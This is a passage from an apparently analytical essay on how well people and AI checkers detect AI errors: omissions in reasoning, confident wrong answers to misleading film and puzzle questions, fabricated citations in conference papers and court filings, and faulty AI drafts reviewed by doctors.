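|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People became worse at telling faulty from clean reasoning | 62.0% | 15.5% | 48.8% | 15.5% | 1.3 to 1.0 |
| People became less willing to report an error | 61.0% | 18.5% | 50.0% | 12.0% | None (1.2) |

Park and colleagues' breakdown by error type confirms that people caught fewer real errors when the wording was confident. Detection fell by up to 10 points compared with neutral wording, and it fell most for omissions. But catches fall in both rows, so we would need the false-alarm rate for each tone to tell which explanation is right.

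Confident wording didn't make people report more trust in the system, so a researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that tone was harmless.

Tone also affects how well a set of probes represents ordinary AI output. In a separate check of six models, Park and colleagues found expressions of certainty in 23% to 36% of outputs and of uncertainty in only 4% to 9%. A test in which a third of the items are hedged therefore includes far more cautious reasoning than those models produced. If people report more errors when the wording is cautious, such a test will overestimate how many they report in practice.

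### Weighting detection by how often each error occurs

The researchers planted the three errors about equally often, but models make some of them more often than others. To see which ones occur naturally, Park and colleagues collected 1,200 chains of thought from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had GPT-4 classify the errors. Omissions, which participants were least likely to catch, were the most common overall. They were especially common in the commercial models, while the open-source models produced more inventions and contradictions. Omissions were also the most common error when people classified 300 outputs from four models by hand.

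It is less clear how often the models left out a necessary step. Park and colleagues report omissions in 56% to 68% of the profiled chains, and elsewhere give 36% to 42% for the commercial models. Yet when they later ran the same prompt on GPT-5.2, they judged that only 23% of its chains contained an error of any kind. GPT-5.2 is newer than the six models and may make fewer errors. But the 56% to 68% may also be a share of the errors found, not of all the chains. If 23% of chains had an error and 60% of those errors were omissions, about 14% of chains would contain an omission, rather than 60%.

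Even the 23% could be too high. Using the same definitions of the three errors, an AI checker also reported errors in 20% of the clean chains, so many of the errors it found in GPT-5.2's reasoning may have been false alarms. These may have been mostly omissions, because when a second AI model re-examined the clean chains, it disagreed with the first mainly about subtle omissions. Park and colleagues base their argument on the ranking of the errors, not the exact rates, which seems right because the rates are so uncertain.

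To estimate how many errors people would catch in practice, we can weight each detection rate by that error's share of all errors:

overall detection = (share of omissions × 39.4%) + (share of contradictions × 69.0%) + (share of inventions × 66.3%)

The shares below are illustrative.

| Omissions | Contradictions | Inventions | Overall detection | Omissions as a share of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
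| 20% | 40% | 40% | 62% | 32% |
| One third | One third | One third | 58% | 48% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 51% | 74% |

Moving from equal shares to 60% omissions lowers overall detection by only about seven points, but it changes the mix of missed errors much more. Nearly three-quarters of the missed errors are then omissions, so training people to spot contradictions would do little to reduce total misses.

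If the mix moved from the first row to the last between two tests, overall detection would fall from 62% to 51% even if people's skill stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting a separate rate for each kind of error. If a new model makes a different mix of errors, readers can then recalculate the overall rate without testing people again, which they couldn't do if the only published figure were 58%.

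The calculation assumes that people notice a natural omission as often as a planted one. It also gives every error equal weight. If a missed contradiction did three times as much harm as a missed omission, a researcher interested in harm would have to give contradictions three times the weight.

### When leaving something out isn't an error

People rarely state every step of an argument. In the parking example, the text has already said that the man has no permit, so reasoning that doesn't repeat this may just be shorter. A participant who noticed the gap, filled it in and answered that there was no error would have read the reasoning well, but the study would have counted this as a miss. If many participants did this, the 39.4% reflects what people are willing to accept more than what they overlook.

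Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have seen some of the omissions as "too obvious to mention". But they define an omission as the loss of a critical premise or step, and human reviewers checked a sample of the edited reasoning. When they repeated their analysis without the borderline omissions, the remaining omissions were still among the strongest predictors of someone missing an error and then agreeing with the verdict or trusting the system.

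Participants also reported an error more than twice as often when a step was missing as when the reasoning was clean, so the missing steps can't all have been trivial. But the reviewers knew to look for omissions, while participants had to decide for themselves whether a missing step was "a factual or logical error". Many people would probably use that phrase only for something false or illogical, so some participants who reported no error may have noticed the gap but not thought it counted.

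A better omission probe would remove something that the reader can't safely fill in. Suppose the text about the parked car didn't say whether the man had a permit. A conclusion that he was in the wrong, reached without considering a permit, would rest on an unchecked fact, and a reader who supplied that fact would be guessing. Researchers could also add a direct follow-up question, as Speckmann and Unkelbach did, asking readers what the conclusion depends on that the reasoning doesn't mention.

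Removing the information completely can be difficult. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to delete single facts from notes of medical consultations. In 55 of 126 attempts, the edited note failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues also had to decide which missing facts mattered, since a concise note can reasonably leave some out. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Two models that used written criteria reached 0.66, although they were a different pair grading different details. Written criteria would also help with omissions in reasoning, because without them researchers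 will disagree about which omissions are errors and which are reasonable shortcuts.

That line is especially hard to draw for moral questions. One reader may think that reasoning about the parked car should mention that the man was in a hurry, while another finds this irrelevant. If the first reader reports an error in the clean version, it is debatable whether that is a false alarm. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, people can usually settle whether a missing step follows from the previous ones. Park and colleagues chose moral judgements partly because they expected errors there to be particularly hard to detect, so the 39.4% may be too low for subjects with clearer answers.

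The disputed verdicts also complicate one of their main conclusions, that people examine reasoning less critically when they agree with the result. Participants who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.29), and everyone answered the question about errors before the one about agreement. Finding an error may have led people to disagree with the verdict, rather than agreement leading them to miss the error. The difference between 4% and 27% false alarms is better evidence that the verdict affects how people judge reasoning, because the researchers controlled the verdicts.

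### AI checkers and the question they are asked

Omissions were also the hardest errors for AI checkers to detect. Park and colleagues gave a checker the same question that participants had answered, then tried two other sets of instructions. One set defined all three kinds of error. The other also told the checker to look for a missing premise that the verdict depended on.

| Instructions | False alarms | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught | d′ for omissions |
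|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question as participants | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Definitions and a focus on omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 |

When the checker was given the participants' question, its results resembled theirs, including the low detection rate for omissions. The definitions raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without adding false alarms, so the 31% partly reflects how the question was worded. The extra focus on omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then reported errors in half of the clean chains, and its d′ for telling omissions from complete reasoning fell.

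Earlier research had found this weakness. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that were good at finding added lines were far worse at finding missing ones. The researchers suggest that a gap gives the model nothing to attend to, and the models improved when a marker showed where each line had been. Those models are now old, but Fox and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. They had AI checkers rate a flawed medical note and a correct version of it. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the checkers rated the correct version higher 79% to 94% of the time, depending on their setup. When the flaw was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

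Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a specific question about each fact. The best version still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

People may notice omissions more easily when they already know what a text should contain. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients about as often as other errors. Doctors probably have a rough idea of what a reply should cover, while Park and colleagues' participants had no such guide for a moral argument.

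Park and colleagues gave their definitions only to AI checkers, so we don't know whether people would improve as much. A researcher could find out by giving the definitions to half of the participants and including items without errors for everyone. If the participants with definitions caught more omissions without raising more false alarms, the way the question was asked would explain much of the low detection rate.

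## Confident wrong answers to misleading questions

Park and colleagues put errors into sound reasoning. Researchers can also choose a question to which the AI gives a wrong but attractive answer. People may accept that answer because they know nothing about the subject, or because they would have made the same mistake themselves. Either way, it is hard to say that they failed to detect an error if they couldn't have answered the question correctly without AI.

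### Film details that a model gets wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about films, over five experiments. One was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The uniform is white and red, but a language model called Step 3.5 Flash variously answered blue, bright yellow, and white with dark blue trim.

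The researchers chose small visual details because people rarely write about them online, so a model trained mostly on online text is likely to make something up. The wrong answers were natural errors, but on questions picked to provoke them. Some participants could consult the AI on each question, and the rest answered alone. All of them could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. In the first experiment, the model answered live. Later experiments used three stored answers per question, and in the last one an answer appeared whether or not the participant wanted it.

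The fourth of the five experiments, which also tested the effect of paying for accuracy, had these results:

| Condition | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay, no AI | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| No pay, AI available | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| Pay, no AI | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| Pay, AI available | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

When people weren't paid, access to AI more than doubled their share of wrong answers. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and the rest from people who would have been right.

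Press coverage, such as *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), reported that accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. Both pairs of figures match the paper but describe different groups of participants. The accuracy figures (27.5% and 9.2%) combine the unpaid participants in the last three experiments. The "I don't know" figures come from the second experiment alone, which had the largest fall of the five. In the others, "I don't know" answers fell from 36% to 6%, 17% to 1%, 32% to 2% and 35% to 1%.

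People probably resisted the AI even less often than the 9% suggests. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the stored answers as incorrect, but two of the 18, white for the uniform and green for a cartoon turtle, are on their own list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied the stored answer every time would have scored about 11% on average.

Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". When AI was available, pay raised accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17% across the three experiments that tested it, with an increase in each. Paid participants also asked for the AI's advice somewhat less often when they could choose whether to see it. Pay had little effect on how often people answered "I don't know" in the first of these experiments. In the other two, which reminded people of the payments at every question, pay raised the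 share of "I don't know" answers from 1–2% to 7–8% among people with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know it was usually wrong. Under the payment rule, people should answer whenever they think they're more likely than not to be right. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe the AI. The experiments can't show whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily with an assistant that is usually right.

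### Why people overestimate a model's accuracy

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied that belief directly. They showed 301 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with a short explanation of each answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini, which are all now old.

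On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, participants rated the right one higher about 59–60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability they assigned to their own answers, was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, those figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for people and 1.0 for the models. The models' internal states therefore held useful information about which answers were wrong that the explanations didn't convey.

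Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. People were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". This fits the effect of tone in Park and colleagues' experiment. People also rated long explanations higher than short ones, and short ones higher than a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

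When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to give a better one. Across these experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Counting only corrected answers would miss much of this suspicion, as it would with the experts in *EduPanel*.

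### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The film questions are hard because few people remember the details, but other questions are misleading because a wrong answer comes to mind at once. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) works through the best-known example, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

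Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this type, taken from versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the assistant.

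| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

When people opened the chat and it gave the wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, they did so 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own reasoning.

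The 79.8% covers only the puzzles where people opened the chat, which they did 52.8% of the time when the assistant was set to be wrong. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such puzzles. Many of these people would have failed anyway, since people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. People also tend to reach the tempting answer by themselves. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a set of 150 similar puzzles on which people working alone gave that answer 55% of the time. The 79.8% should therefore not be read as the share of errors that people could have caught but didn't.

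We can estimate how often the wrong advice caused people's errors. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower with a wrong assistant than with no AI. If the assistant had no effect when people left the chat closed, and its wrong answers never led anyone to the right one, then without the AI people would have solved about a third (14 of every 42) of the puzzles on which they followed its wrong advice. On the other two-thirds, they would have missed or made the same error on their own.

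Agreement with a wrong answer doesn't show how the person reached it. Someone might work out that the ball costs 10 cents, then open the chat to check and find that the AI gives the same answer. Shaw and Nave would count this as surrender, although the person did reason about the puzzle. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same objection to any measure that counts only accepted advice.

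### Comparing with the same questions without AI

The remedy is an *unaided control*, in which people answer the same questions without AI. Both teams included one, so we can calculate the percentage drop in right answers when wrong advice was available. The film figures below are averages over the three experiments that tested the effect of pay. The puzzle figures come from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which half the participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

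| Task | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice available | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, no pay | 27.5% | 9.2% | 67% |
| Films, pay | 29.1% | 15.9% | 45% |
| Puzzles, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Puzzles, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

In the puzzle experiment, pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice after opening the chat, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduced surrender, but people may have rejected more bad advice mainly because they were working harder on the puzzles. With pay and feedback, they also solved far more puzzles in the control, without AI, and wrong advice still made them miss a little over a quarter of the answers they would have got right. That fraction is a rough estimate because each participant in this experiment solved only one puzzle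 without AI.

With the films, extra effort can't do much for someone who doesn't remember the uniform, and pay hardly changed the accuracy of people without AI. So the improvement among people with AI probably reflects less reliance on it.

The control questions, which people answer without AI, have to be the same ones that are shown with wrong AI answers. Suppose people answer 80% of one set of questions correctly without AI, and 20% of a second set. If researchers used the first set as the control and showed wrong AI answers only on the second, people might score 20% on the second set. The AI would then appear to have cut their correct answers by three-quarters, when it had no effect.

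A separate control group gives only an average, so researchers can't use it to tell which individuals knew the answer. To find out, they can have each person answer before and after seeing the advice, as Bo and colleagues did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice, and notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matched the AI's. With puzzles like the bat and ball, this rule would exclude many trials. Answering first also makes people think about the question before they see the advice, so they may catch more errors than they would in ordinary use.

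A correct first answer can still be a guess. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues wrote 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. In an initial test without AI, people averaged 47% correct, no better than chance, and the rate for individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. In the first main experiment, participants answered all the questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant.

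One group's assistant was right about the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer with 24 people who had initially chosen the right one, and 96% of them switched. Jones and colleagues had deliberately picked the question on which each person felt least sure, and participants' average confidence on these final questions was only 21%. The researchers therefore compared switching with a chance level that was based on each person's confidence and averaged 40%. People switched much more often than chance, but some of those who switched had known little about the answer to begin with.

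People may also be able to notice more errors than an unaided control suggests. Someone who doesn't remember that the uniform was white and red may still be certain that it wasn't yellow. Likewise, checking that a 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20 is easier than finding the right price. To measure what people can notice, researchers could show another group the same wrong answers, without saying that they came from an AI, and ask whether each one is right. If hardly anyone objected to an answer, that item would be of little use for studying how AI affects error detection.

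### What the selection does to everyday estimates

Choosing questions because the AI fails on them is a good way to study wrong advice, since an accurate assistant would supply few errors. But it makes the results a poor guide to whether using AI lowers accuracy overall. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people did better with the assistant than without it on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. If people's behaviour stayed the same at other error rates, access to the assistant would raise accuracy as long as it was right on more than 36% of the puzzles:

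(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36

Almost none of the advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was correct, so nobody can do this calculation for the films. The researchers write that they were not trying to estimate the overall accuracy of AI assistants.

The selection of questions also affects the overconfidence result. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' internal confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions right. If the models did better on ordinary questions, someone with an accurate sense of their usual performance would have overestimated them on these.

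The test could understate or overstate the share of errors that people catch in everyday use. Attractive wrong answers to obscure questions should lower the share, because in everyday use some of the AI's errors concern things people know well, and people can look up answers that matter to them. But an assistant that is wrong half the time gives people more reason for suspicion than one that rarely fails, especially if they learn the right answers as they go. Jones and colleagues found that people came to trust a helpful assistant more than an unhelpful one only when they got such feedback. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

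Questions selected in this way also go out of date. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models got most of them right. All three failed on the hardest, which asks what vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Researchers who looked for new failures every year would probably end up with more and more obscure questions, which people would also know less about. As with newly written fabrications, people could then detect fewer errors without having become less skilled, and researchers would need a new unaided control to tell that the questions had become harder.

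## Fabricated citations

A probe with an invented reference mostly tests whether people check, and only to a small extent what they know. Almost anyone with a search engine can find out within a minute or so that the cited work doesn't exist, whereas people who don't remember the uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* have little chance of catching a wrong answer about it without help. But people have to decide to search, since careful reading rarely reveals an invented reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several language models, describes such references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones until someone verifies them.

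### From invented works to misused ones

A citation can be false even when the work it cites exists. The table below starts with the errors that take the least work to expose. The research examples come from Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classified 100 false citations from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The legal example comes from Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

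| What is wrong | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The work doesn't exist | "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", supposedly from a 2023 conference | Search for the title |
| The work exists, but the details are wrong | A real paper on testing language models, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference | Find the paper and compare each detail |
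| The work exists but doesn't say what the writer claims | Real court decisions that a lawyer's brief described inaccurately | Read the relevant part of the source |

The brief came from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute. The opposing side told the court that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The lawyer admitted to revising it with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed the errors in either version.

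In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say they think real works cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented works, and harder to detect. Tay, a university librarian, lists such miscitations among the subtler problems that remain, along with small errors in citation details. Wrong details usually do the least harm because a reader can still find the work, so errors that are harder to detect aren't always more harmful.

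A link can make an invented work harder to catch, depending on how the reader checks it. One citation in Ansari's set has a made-up title, but its identifier is valid and opens a real paper by other people on arXiv, a site for research preprints. A reader who clicks the link and sees a real paper may stop there, while one who searches for the title will find no match.

Ansari rated this kind of citation very hard to detect and rated complete inventions easy. Yet 66 of the 100 citations were mainly complete inventions. The ratings could still be right, because nobody knows how many of each kind the papers contained before review. But they are one person's judgement, and in the Moses illusion experiments, researchers' advance labels were a poor guide to how often people noticed errors.

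### False citations in accepted papers and court filings

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, is the source of the 100 citations. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented references, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and found the citations in 53 of them, or about 1%. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

Ansari classified two of the 100 fabricated citations as unfilled placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname". Readers can see that error without a search, so the reviewers either paid little attention to the reference list or assumed the authors would fix it. Authors can also change references after review, so reviewers may never have seen some of the 100.

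Other conferences have had the same problem:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those appeared at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.
- ACL, another of the three, found over 100 accepted papers with citations to non-existent work during its final checks in 2026, and rejected them. Reviewers had already identified many invented references in other submissions.
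- GPTZero found 50 invented citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Fortune (2026) reported that peer reviewers had already missed them.

Medical journals also publish invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

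In law, the best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK by October 2026.

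Lawyers sometimes submit fabricated citations several times before anyone stops them. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing clients in an insurance dispute after the attorney relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and legal holdings in three filings.

### Why these counts don't give a detection rate

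To calculate a detection rate, we need to know how many errors people caught and how many they missed. Court databases cover only the errors that somebody caught. Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database behind the figure of 2,000 tracks legal decisions, so it can't include an invented case that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Audits of accepted papers, by contrast, cover only the errors that reviewers missed.

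ACL's organisers said reviewers caught "many" invented references but gave a figure only for those they missed, so we can't calculate the detection rate. If reviewers missed 100 affected papers, for example, the rate would be 50% if they caught 100 others and 90% if they caught 900.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring a detection rate by following 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% remained after publication. Reviewers and editors didn't necessarily catch the other 14.7%, since the authors may have found the errors themselves or cut the passage for another reason. The sample also excludes papers that journals rejected, perhaps in some cases because a reviewer had found a fake reference.

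Audits that look for fabricated citations can also flag real ones. ICLR (2026) found that its automated check of submissions wrongly flagged many real references, such as foreign works whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 939 citations in AI survey papers that an automated check couldn't match to a real work. It attributed 78.5% to text-extraction errors and classed only 5.1% as citing works that seemed not to exist.

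Audits of the same conference can also disagree. GPTZero found invented citations in about 1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely invented citations in roughly 5%. It also counted real works cited with a substantially wrong author list, but GPTZero's set included some of those too, so differing definitions may not explain much of the gap. GPTZero may have missed many false citations, or some that *Phantom References* counted as likely invented may be real.

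Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references without judging each one. They measured how often references had no match before people used language models, attributed that rate to typos and search failures, and counted only the excess in later papers. They estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method gives a better estimate of how common invented references are, but it can't measure how many of them people notice.

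A rise in reported cases may also mean that more people are checking. Nature (2026) reports that efforts over the past year have begun to uncover invented citations in the literature. Without those efforts, many of these citations would probably have gone uncounted.

### How references affected people's ratings of chatbot answers

People may skip the check because a long list of references is reassuring in itself. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small exploratory study, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked at how their own research team judged chatbot answers. Three members evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two analysts judged the same answers before studying the evaluators' responses, and a sixth member collected and anonymised the material.

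The team ran the study in three rounds, using ten prompts mostly about real events, then seven about everyday problems such as refunds for delayed buses, and finally six designed to provoke errors, including one about an AI summit that never took place. A copying mistake made the first round's reference ratings unusable, so the findings on citations come from the other two.

In the second round, evaluators were asked directly on the form whether the references were real, credible and relevant. One DeepSeek answer, about the 2025 power cut in Portugal and Spain, was missing 48 of its sources. Oliveira and colleagues report that no evaluator mentioned these 48 and that the average score was close to 5 out of 5. One evaluator did remark that some references were missing, but found the two available ones credible.

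The evaluators tended to treat the number of references as a sign of credibility. On a question about crime in Portugal, they rated Gemini's references as more credible than Le Chat's, although the analysts considered more than half of Gemini's nine references irrelevant. The evaluators were also more satisfied with longer answers. In the third round, Gemini described the nonexistent summit and cited credible pages on related topics, and not every evaluator noticed that it was made up.

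Oliveira and colleagues had only three evaluators, who all knew the purpose of the study, and no control group. They also didn't vary the number of references separately from the length, fluency or content of an answer. The evaluators and analysts reported being overloaded, which could explain some of the missed errors. The finding on length fits Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, which are stronger evidence because they varied the length of explanations. But the effect of references may depend on how people use them, since source citations made people less likely to rely on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

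Researchers could test the effect directly by showing one group an answer with two references and another group the same answer with ten. Half the references in each version would be invented. The researchers could compare how credible each group found the answer and how many references people opened.

CIDRAP reports that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. The researchers who conducted the *Lancet* audit take this as confirmation that reviewers don't routinely verify references. This error rate is weaker evidence about whether reviewers open them, because a reviewer could read the cited paper and still overlook a wrong page number.

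### Testing whether people check or what they know

Knowing a field can give people a reason to check a citation. Times Higher Education's *‘ChatGPT-generated reading list’ sparks AI peer review debate* describes a social scientist who came across four literature reviews in his field that he had never heard of. He found this strange, looked into it and concluded that AI had invented them. Someone from another field would have had no reason to suspect them. In rare cases, people know enough to recognize a fabricated citation without searching. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that a paper cited an article attributed to the site's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, who never wrote it.

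But knowing a field can also make a false citation look credible. *Testing Our Foundations* found a reference to a real paper in which every listed author was wrong, though all were prominent in the field. An expert might recognise the names and check no further, much as people miss that a question about the Ark names Moses instead of Noah. Zhao and colleagues found that identifiable researchers named in invented references had 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references.

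Papers with invented references also tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had previously published 62.1% fewer papers than last authors in a comparison group. These less experienced authors may have known the literature less well, but they may also have relied on AI more or had fewer colleagues to check their work.

As with security flaws, a second test that explicitly tells people to check for errors can show whether they have lost an ability or just use it less. If analysts catch fewer invented references than a year earlier but still identify nearly all of them when asked to check which works exist, they haven't lost the skill. A reminder or an automated check would probably help them more than training.

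A real source cited for a false claim tests more knowledge. Imagine an AI summary that cites the Polish colonoscopy study as showing that doctors missed more cancers after using AI. A reader who opens the study has to recognise that it measured how often doctors found adenomas, which are precancerous, and didn't count missed cancers. Researchers can record whether people open the source and, separately, whether those who open it report the error:

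| | Opened the source | Reported the error after opening it | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| A year later, people check less | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| A year later, people understand less | 40% | 37.5% | 15% |

In these invented figures, nobody reports the error without opening the source. Overall detection halves in both later tests, but only the last row suggests a loss of skill. Real results would be harder to interpret, because people who check fewer sources may open only those that look suspicious, or only those on topics they know well.

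### Search, time and links

If participants can't search, hardly anyone will identify an invented reference, and those who report one may be guessing. A test of checking habits should therefore allow search and avoid drawing attention to the references. Researchers should also log searches and opened links, because a person may check and reach the wrong conclusion, or object without checking.

The test needs real references as clean items, including some to obscure works. Otherwise, someone who rejected every unfamiliar title would look like a careful checker. Researchers also need to search for each invented work before every test. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works listed in Google Scholar because other papers had cited them, so a participant's search could return an apparent match. Researchers could cause this problem themselves by publishing their invented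 references online between tests.

A time limit can keep participants from checking every reference in a long list. At a minute per reference, a participant with ten minutes can check ten. If one reference in a list of 30 is invented, a participant who checks ten at random will find it a third of the time. If the list has only ten references, the participant will find it every time. A researcher who lengthened the list between two tests could therefore mistake the effect of the time limit for a decline in checking.

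The format of a fabricated reference affects how easily people can detect it. Plain text requires a search, a dead link is an immediate warning, and a link to an unrelated paper can reassure someone who doesn't compare the titles. Newer interfaces may show a preview of the source, which could expose a mismatch without a click. Repeated tests should therefore keep the same format, or a change in the interface could look like a change in people's habits.

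People may check less in a test than at work, where mistakes can have consequences. Tay reports that arXiv may ban authors from submitting for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check AI-generated content. But employers may automate part of the checking. Russinovich and colleagues' tool checked references for about four cents per paper in one large scan. If such tools become standard, people will have less need to check whether a work exists, and probes that cite real sources for false claims will be more relevant to the checking that remains.

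## Wrong advice and faulty drafts given to doctors

Anyone with a search engine can expose an invented reference, but noticing an error in medical advice usually takes medical knowledge. In three experiments, doctors often missed such errors despite having that knowledge. The errors ranged from a misspelled drug name to a wrong number on a scale.

### Four faulty replies to patients

Many patients in the US write to their doctors through an online portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the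 drafts contained errors:

| Error in the draft | Kind of error | What a doctor needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Inaccuracy | A close look at the name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Inaccuracy | The current advice |
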